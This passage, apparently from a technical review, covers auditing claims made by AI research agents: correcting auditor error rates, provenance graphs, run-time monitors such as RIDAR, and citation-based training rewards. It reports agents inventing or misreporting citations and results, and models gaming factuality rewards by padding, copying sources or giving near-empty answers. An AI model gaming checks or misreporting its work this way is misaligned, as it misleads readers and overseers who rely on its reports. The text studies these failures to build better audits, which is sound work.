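A test can also penalize an auditor for being right. If one of the 25 unaltered claims was already wrong, an auditor that notices will be marked down for a false alarm. A test can also hide mistakes if the answer key and the auditor depend on the same software. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own claim checker, ARATest. The checker and the programs that produced the answer key used the same code to read the evidence, so if that code misread a table, both could be wrong and the test would report success.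 The planted faults also left out common problems such as wrong denominators and swapped rows.

To make their planted errors more realistic, Huang and colleagues collected real failures and edited sentences from reports to reproduce them, for example by attaching a finding to the wrong citation, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. An auditor's developer can also keep a collection of natural errors from past audits. This collection will lack the errors that every past auditor missed, so someone should check a random sample of claims that passed.

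### Estimating the true number of unsupported claims

Once the auditor's error rates are known, they can be used to correct its count. Let:

- q be the share of all claims that the auditor flags;
- h be its hit rate, the share of unsupported claims that it flags;
- f be its false alarm rate, the share of supported claims that it flags;
- u be the true share of unsupported claims.

The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms, so:

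q = h × u + f × (1 − u)

Solving for u gives:

u = (q − f) / (h − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose an auditor flags 64% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones, roughly the rates of the LLM verifier that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested. If it flags 20% of the claims in a set of reports, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.64 − 0.05), or about 25%. For 1,000 claims, the expected numbers are:

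| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 163 | 91 | 254 |
| Supported | 37 | 709 | 746 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

About 81% of the flags are correct, and about 11% of the claims that passed are unsupported. The correction can't say which ones.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because the 64% hit rate comes from only 53 unsupported claims. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 76%, which would move the estimate from 33% down to 21%. The false alarm rate, measured on 158 supported claims, could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, which would move the estimate from 28% down to 19%. If the 20% flag rate also came from a random sample of 200 claims, the combined margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. Measuring a hit rate of 64% to within 10 points takes about 90 unsupported claims with reliable labels.

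### When the correction breaks down

The formula assumes that the auditor's error rates are the same in the new reports as in the test, but they may differ because the hit rate depends on the kinds of errors. The verifier's only misses were misattributed numbers, of which it caught 28 of 47. If it flagged 20% of the claims in a new set of reports, the estimated share of unsupported claims would depend on the type of error. The estimate would be 16% if every unsupported number were absent from the files and the verifier caught them all, and 27% if every one were misattributed.

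The formula is also almost useless when an auditor flags supported and unsupported claims at similar rates. The text-only referees in the 936-agent study objected to 69% of flawed drafts and 63% of corrected ones. Because the gap is only 6 points, a 2-point change in the overall flag rate moves the estimate by 32 points. If the overall flag rate is lower than the auditor's false alarm rate, the estimate is negative. A negative estimate may mean that few claims are unsupported, or that the false alarm rate is lower in these reports than it was in the test.

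Correcting a report and auditing it again can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose an agent fixes all 200 flagged claims in the example, and the same auditor accepts the fixes and again passes the other 800. With no claims flagged, the formula gives a negative number, which a user would read as zero. But the report still contains the 91 unsupported claims that the auditor missed, about 9% of the total.

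If the model that supplies the labels shares the auditor's blind spots, both accept the same bad claims, so the auditor's measured hit rate is too high and the corrected estimate of bad claims is too low. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share.

When the old error rates may not apply, it is safer to check random samples of flagged and unflagged claims from the new reports by hand. Suppose 32 of 40 flagged claims and 9 of 80 unflagged ones turn out to be unsupported. If the auditor flagged 20% of all claims, the estimated share of unsupported claims is 0.20 × 32/40 + 0.80 × 9/80, or 25%. This method takes 120 checks and still depends on the accuracy of the people who make them, but it doesn't require the auditor to make the same mistakes on every agent's work.

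## Building agents whose claims can be checked, and acting on what audits find

Much of the work in a claim audit is finding the evidence behind each claim. An agent can spare the auditor this search by recording the link when it makes the claim. In the run on method A, the record might grow like this:

- When a training run ends, a program saves the error with its method, metric, seed and file, in a place the agent can't edit.
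- When the agent reads paper P, the program saves a copy of the page, the relevant passage and the time.
- When the agent averages the three results, it records the calculation and the three entries it used.
- When it writes that method A cuts error by 12% on average, it attaches the label of that calculation to the sentence.

An auditor can then trace the sentence back to the calculation and the three runs. Saving the full state of a project after every query, as DiscoveryAgent does, also helps, but the auditor still has to work out which result a claim is based on.

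### A graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims

Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard for such records, Auditable Autonomous Research, but report no experiments. The agent builds a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each source has a link, an excerpt and a time. Each reasoning step has the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. Each claim has its wording and its place in the report. The arrows connecting these entries are labelled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" arrow also has a strength v between 0 and 1.

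The standard has four measures:

- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims
- Provenance soundness = citations with v above a chosen threshold / all citations
- Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all conflicts between sources
- Audit effort = minutes an expert needs to check a sample of claims / claims in the sample

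Suppose a report makes four claims, and the threshold for v is 0.5.

| Claim | Cites | v | Complete path | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A cuts error by 12% on average | The result file | 0.95 | Yes | 2 |
| The standard baseline struggles with long documents | Paper P | 0.90 | Yes | 3 |
| Method B costs less to run than method C | Papers Q and R, which give one cost each | 0.30 and 0.30 | Yes | 5 |
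| Method A is the best choice for long documents | Nothing | None | No | 10 |

The agent also read paper W, which contradicts P, and paper X, which gives a different cost for method B than Q does. In its report, the agent mentions the disagreement between Q and X but leaves out W. Coverage is 3/4, or 75%. Soundness is 2/4, or 50%. Transparency is 1/2, or 50%, and the average effort is 20/4, or 5 minutes.

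The example shows two weaknesses in the metrics. Soundness scores each citation separately, so Q and R both fail even though together they prove the claim. Judged together, they would pass and soundness would be 100%. Transparency counts only conflicts among sources the agent found. If the agent had never found W, its transparency would have been 100%, so a careless search can improve the score.

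The standard also defines a source as external evidence that the agent retrieved. The result file in the first row counts only if we stretch that definition, which is a serious gap for agents that run experiments.

The paper's example is inconsistent. It has three claims and four citations, and gives a soundness of 0.25. The caption explains this as one valid citation out of four, but the text explains it as one claim out of four with a complete path. The example also counts conflicts between a source and a claim, while the formula counts conflicts between two sources. Two teams applying the standard could easily get different scores for the same report.

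### Verification without re-running anything

The standard requires that a reviewer be able to verify an auditable agent's claims with little effort, using only the report, the graph and the cited sources. An agent fails if the reviewer has to re-run experiments or piece together its reasoning from logs.

This is a reasonable goal for the agent's designer, since few readers will ever re-run an experiment. It is risky as a limit on the auditor, because the agent writes much of the graph. Claude Fable 5's faulty checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and a graph built from that report would have shown a complete path to a false claim. The standard would also deprive auditors of the logs and code that made Luo and colleagues' auditor much more accurate. A better rule would require most claims to be checkable from the graph and let the auditor open the files and re-run the code for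 any claim.

### Objections to keeping such records

One of the four objections Rasheed and colleagues answer is that bigger models will make the records unnecessary. They reply that writing well and attributing correctly are different skills, and that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is true. The point about readers holds however good the model is. But their evidence that current models still fail comes from an evaluation of the original AI Scientist, which ran on a 2024 model. Better models do seem to help, since GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check far more often than most other agents in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues.

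They reply to the objection that graphs cost too much by saying that graphs have lowered costs or improved answers in other systems. Those systems use graphs as the agent's working memory, so we can't infer from the savings what it costs to record evidence for an auditor. They also say that automatic graph checks take milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for confirming that a path exists, but deciding whether a source supports a claim takes a language model or a person and accounts for most of the cost.

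Others object that checking delays the agent. The reply is that a short delay prevents hours of debugging later. The example is again The AI Scientist's efficiency claim, but the evaluators didn't report how long it took them to check that claim.

The last objection is that ordinary logs are enough. The reply that logs don't explain the agent's reasoning undervalues them, but a log that links claims to results would clearly be quicker to audit than one that doesn't.

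### How ScientistOne ties claims to evidence

ScientistOne, the Google system, keeps links of this kind while it works:

1. It searches a scholarly database, starting from a few known papers, and reads up to 100 papers in full. Every reference comes from the database, not from the model's memory.
2. Several agents try solutions in parallel, and a fixed program scores them. According to Meng and Pfister, the scores go into a read-only record.
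3. A writing agent drafts an outline in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to its evidence, such as a log line or a citation.
4. A program checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score matches the best run. A language model looks for exaggeration, contradictions and unfair comparisons. The system then rewrites or drops the faulty claims, and repeats this step until the outline stops improving.
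5. The writing agent turns the outline into a paper, and a component called the Claim Verifier checks each claim again, since rewording can introduce new errors. A final pass corrects the claims that fail and strips out the tags.

Because of that final pass, a reader of the finished paper can't see the links. An outside auditor would need the tagged draft.

*ScientistOne* reports that 627 of 639 numerical claims in its 15 papers, or 98.1%, matched the log line given in their tag. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors, and at most four were real mismatches. But the check allows a 5% difference, so a reported 12% would match a logged 11.5%. It also doesn't test whether the tag points to the right run, so if the writing agent copied a number from the wrong run and tagged that run's line, the number would pass. The 98% therefore can't be compared with the much lower shares that Alfaqeeh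 and colleagues' checker certified for other agents.

ScientistOne was first or tied for first on every check in Google's audit of five systems. Its lead over the best rival on each check was small, but no rival did well on all the checks. The same team built ScientistOne and the audit, and the five systems differ in much more than their record-keeping, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the tags.

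The audit also checked only whether ScientistOne's references exist, not whether they support its claims. The Claim Verifier does check support, but against the cited paper's abstract, so it can't confirm a detail that appears only in the full text.

The Claim Verifier also can't check vague praise such as "near-optimal", because it can't compare the phrase with a number. Such phrases tended to appear in the ScientistOne papers that an automated reviewer rejected. The reviewer, built by some of the same researchers, accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and at most 2 of 15 from any other system.

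### Repairing everything that depends on a faulty step

When an audit finds a bad claim, correcting the sentence may not be enough, because the fault may lie earlier in the research. In *EviGraph*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that uses its evidence graph to decide what to redo. The graph links each claim to a finding, the experiment that produced the finding, and the hypothesis that the experiment tested. If a language model inspecting the links finds a weak one, the system repairs the earliest faulty entry and regenerates everything that depends on it. The system goes back to an earlier version if the repair creates more weak entries or breaks a sound chain.

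In one run, the agent set out to address overly complicated text classifiers, but its hypothesis was about the model's attention patterns. The experiment had run without errors, so a check for completed steps would have found nothing wrong. The inspection found that the hypothesis didn't match the problem, and the system redid the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim in that order.

The researchers compared EviGraph with two other systems, all running on the same language model.

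| System | Claims traceable to the run | Reported numbers that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.2% |

The abstract's "40.19%" improvement in claim support is relative, and the absolute gain over AutoResearchClaw is 11 percentage points. More surprisingly, most of the claims in EviGraph's finished papers could not be traced, even though it doesn't start writing until every claim in its graph has a complete chain. Ren and colleagues explain that the program that extracts claims from the papers also picks up broad and implicit ones. The writing agent may also add claims that aren't in the graph, or the inspection may accept weak chains. Whatever the cause, checking claims before writing doesn't replace auditing the finished text.

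The graph also leaves out the results of pilot experiments. EviGraph first tries several research directions in small pilots and keeps the one with the best results. In the run on text classifiers, each pilot used only 10 samples. An auditor who saw only the graph would not know about the discarded directions.

### Correcting an agent while it is still running

RIDAR, the detector that found violations in 299 of 300 runs, has a second version that intervenes during a run. A language-model agent reads the trajectory in sections as it grows. When this agent has enough evidence of a violation, a rule-based program passes the finding to the research agent at the next opportunity.

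Many faults appear only in the final report, when the research agent has no steps left to receive feedback. So when the agent tries to finish, the program keeps the session open while the monitor reads the rest of the trajectory. The agent then gets the monitor's findings, corrects its work and resubmits it. This repeats until the work passes or reaches a limit on time or rounds.

Siow and colleagues ran three research agents on 20 tasks with the monitor, and compared each of the 60 runs with an earlier run of the same task by the same agent without it. The average number of violations remaining at the end fell 36.8%, from 14.9 to 9.4. Of the total drop of 328 violations, 198 were invented citations, misrepresented citations or misreported work. An agent can often fix these by editing the report, which may be why they fell the most.

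The true reduction is probably somewhat smaller. The detector that counted the remaining violations uses the same model and questions as the monitor, so both are likely to miss the same violations. If the detector's measured precision and recall apply here, a run without the monitor has about 15.6 real violations, of which the detector finds 13.0 and misses 2.6. If the monitor removes none of those 2.6, the total falls to about 10.8, a reduction of 31%. The monitored agents also had extra rounds to revise, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those rounds from the effect of the feedback.

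To find out why violations persisted, the researchers examined the eight pairs in which the monitored run ended with more violations than the original. These eight runs had 67 remaining violations:

| Cause | Share | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor didn't detect it | 85.1% | 57 |
| Time ran out before the feedback reached the agent | 10.4% | 7 |
| The agent repaired it only partly, or repeated it later | 4.5% | 3 |

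The monitor misses more violations than the full detector because no second agent verifies its work and some violations become apparent only once the run is complete. Agents seldom ignored the feedback. However, these 67 violations are only about 12% of those that remained in the 60 runs, and they come from the runs where the monitor did worst, so undetected violations may be a smaller share in other runs.

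Someone also has to decide what happens when the agent can't fix a problem. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of research agents in which every subtask comes with an evidence package and an audit result. If the audit fails, a person can review the work, the agents can renegotiate the task, or another agent can take it over. The case study so far, on writing a paper, illustrates this process but doesn't show whether it makes the claims more reliable.

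### Rewarding agents for citations that hold up

Developers can also use audit scores in training, so that the agent makes fewer unsupported claims. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DR Tulu*, where they trained a small deep research agent with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from checklists that a language model wrote for each question and updated during training. A smaller part came from citations that supported the agent's claims.

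On a benchmark of scientific questions, citation precision rose by 25.2 percentage points and citation recall by 20.0. The reports' coverage of the expected content also rose by 11.0 points, and their depth by 9.2.

It is less clear whether the citation reward caused the improvement. The researchers switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped helping and was greatly slowing training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citations had become worse, which suggests the reward matters. But when they continued one training run both with and without the reward, overall performance was about the same.

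Agents can also satisfy a citation reward without doing better research. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision because a copied sentence nearly always matches its source. Their checklists can penalise such behaviour once it appears.

The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), adapted from DR Tulu's, has another loophole, which is that an agent can raise its score by adding sentences that need no citation. A cited claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited sentence scores 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't, as with a transition or a summary. Suppose the reward averages these scores. A report with six fully supported cited claims and four unsupported ones would get 0.6. Adding ten transitional sentences would raise that to 16/20, or 0.8, without fixing any of the unsupported claims.

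*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that the usual method of rewarding only a correct final answer lets agents take shortcuts and invent facts along the way. Its reward also covers the facts that lead to the answer and how well the evidence connects them. It reports that the trained agents also do well on open-ended research tasks, but task performance doesn't measure whether citations support the agents' claims.

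### Whether the claims become safer and emptier

Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from language models trained to be accurate, rather than from research agents. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for the share of its claims that were supported. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the added facts were less relevant. When the researchers also rewarded relevance, the share still rose by 23.1 points, and judges preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time.

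Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one small model with this method and four others. With one small exception, none of the five gave a real improvement over the untrained model on a common benchmark. They trained the model less than the original studies did, only a tenth as much for the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, so the original gains may still be real.

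Their results show several ways to look accurate while saying less:

- A model trained with the method FAITH gave the highest share of supported claims in biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. But it made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6. Its training had favoured very short answers.
- A model trained with the method FLAME was right on 21.5% of the short questions it attempted, up from 18.1%. It declined to answer more often, and its accuracy over all questions didn't improve.
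- The reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies by the model trained on it.

The reward allows padding, but it may not have caused the irrelevant claims. Across the methods that produced full-length biographies, the share with such claims ranged from 36% to 46%, and this model was at the low end.

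An example shows why the choice of reward matters. Suppose a question calls for 20 findings, and an agent could write any of three reports. The detailed report makes 20 relevant claims, 15 of them supported. The thin report makes five relevant claims, all supported. The padded report adds 20 true but irrelevant claims to the detailed one. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.

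| Report | Claims supported | Findings supplied, of 20 | Claims both needed and supported | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Thin | 100% | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Padded | 88% | 75% | 38% | 50% |

Only a score that combines support with the findings supplied puts the detailed report first. A reward based only on support favours the thin report, and one based only on findings doesn't separate the detailed report from the padded one. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) similarly combines a coverage reward with a requirement that each part of an answer be necessary and correct. It reports less gaming of the reward and better results than other checklist-based training methods.

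Even the combined score can reward vague claims. "Method A can reduce error" is relevant and supported, so it might earn as much credit as the 12% figure unless the checklist requires the size of the effect. DR Tulu's gains in coverage and depth suggest that its reports didn't get thinner, but they don't show whether individual claims became more cautious.

Once an auditor's score is used as a reward, it measures the agent less reliably, because training can favour whatever errors the auditor misses. Developers should test the trained agent with a different auditor and check a sample of its claims by hand. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside any accuracy score, which would have exposed the model that averaged 0.6 claims per biography.
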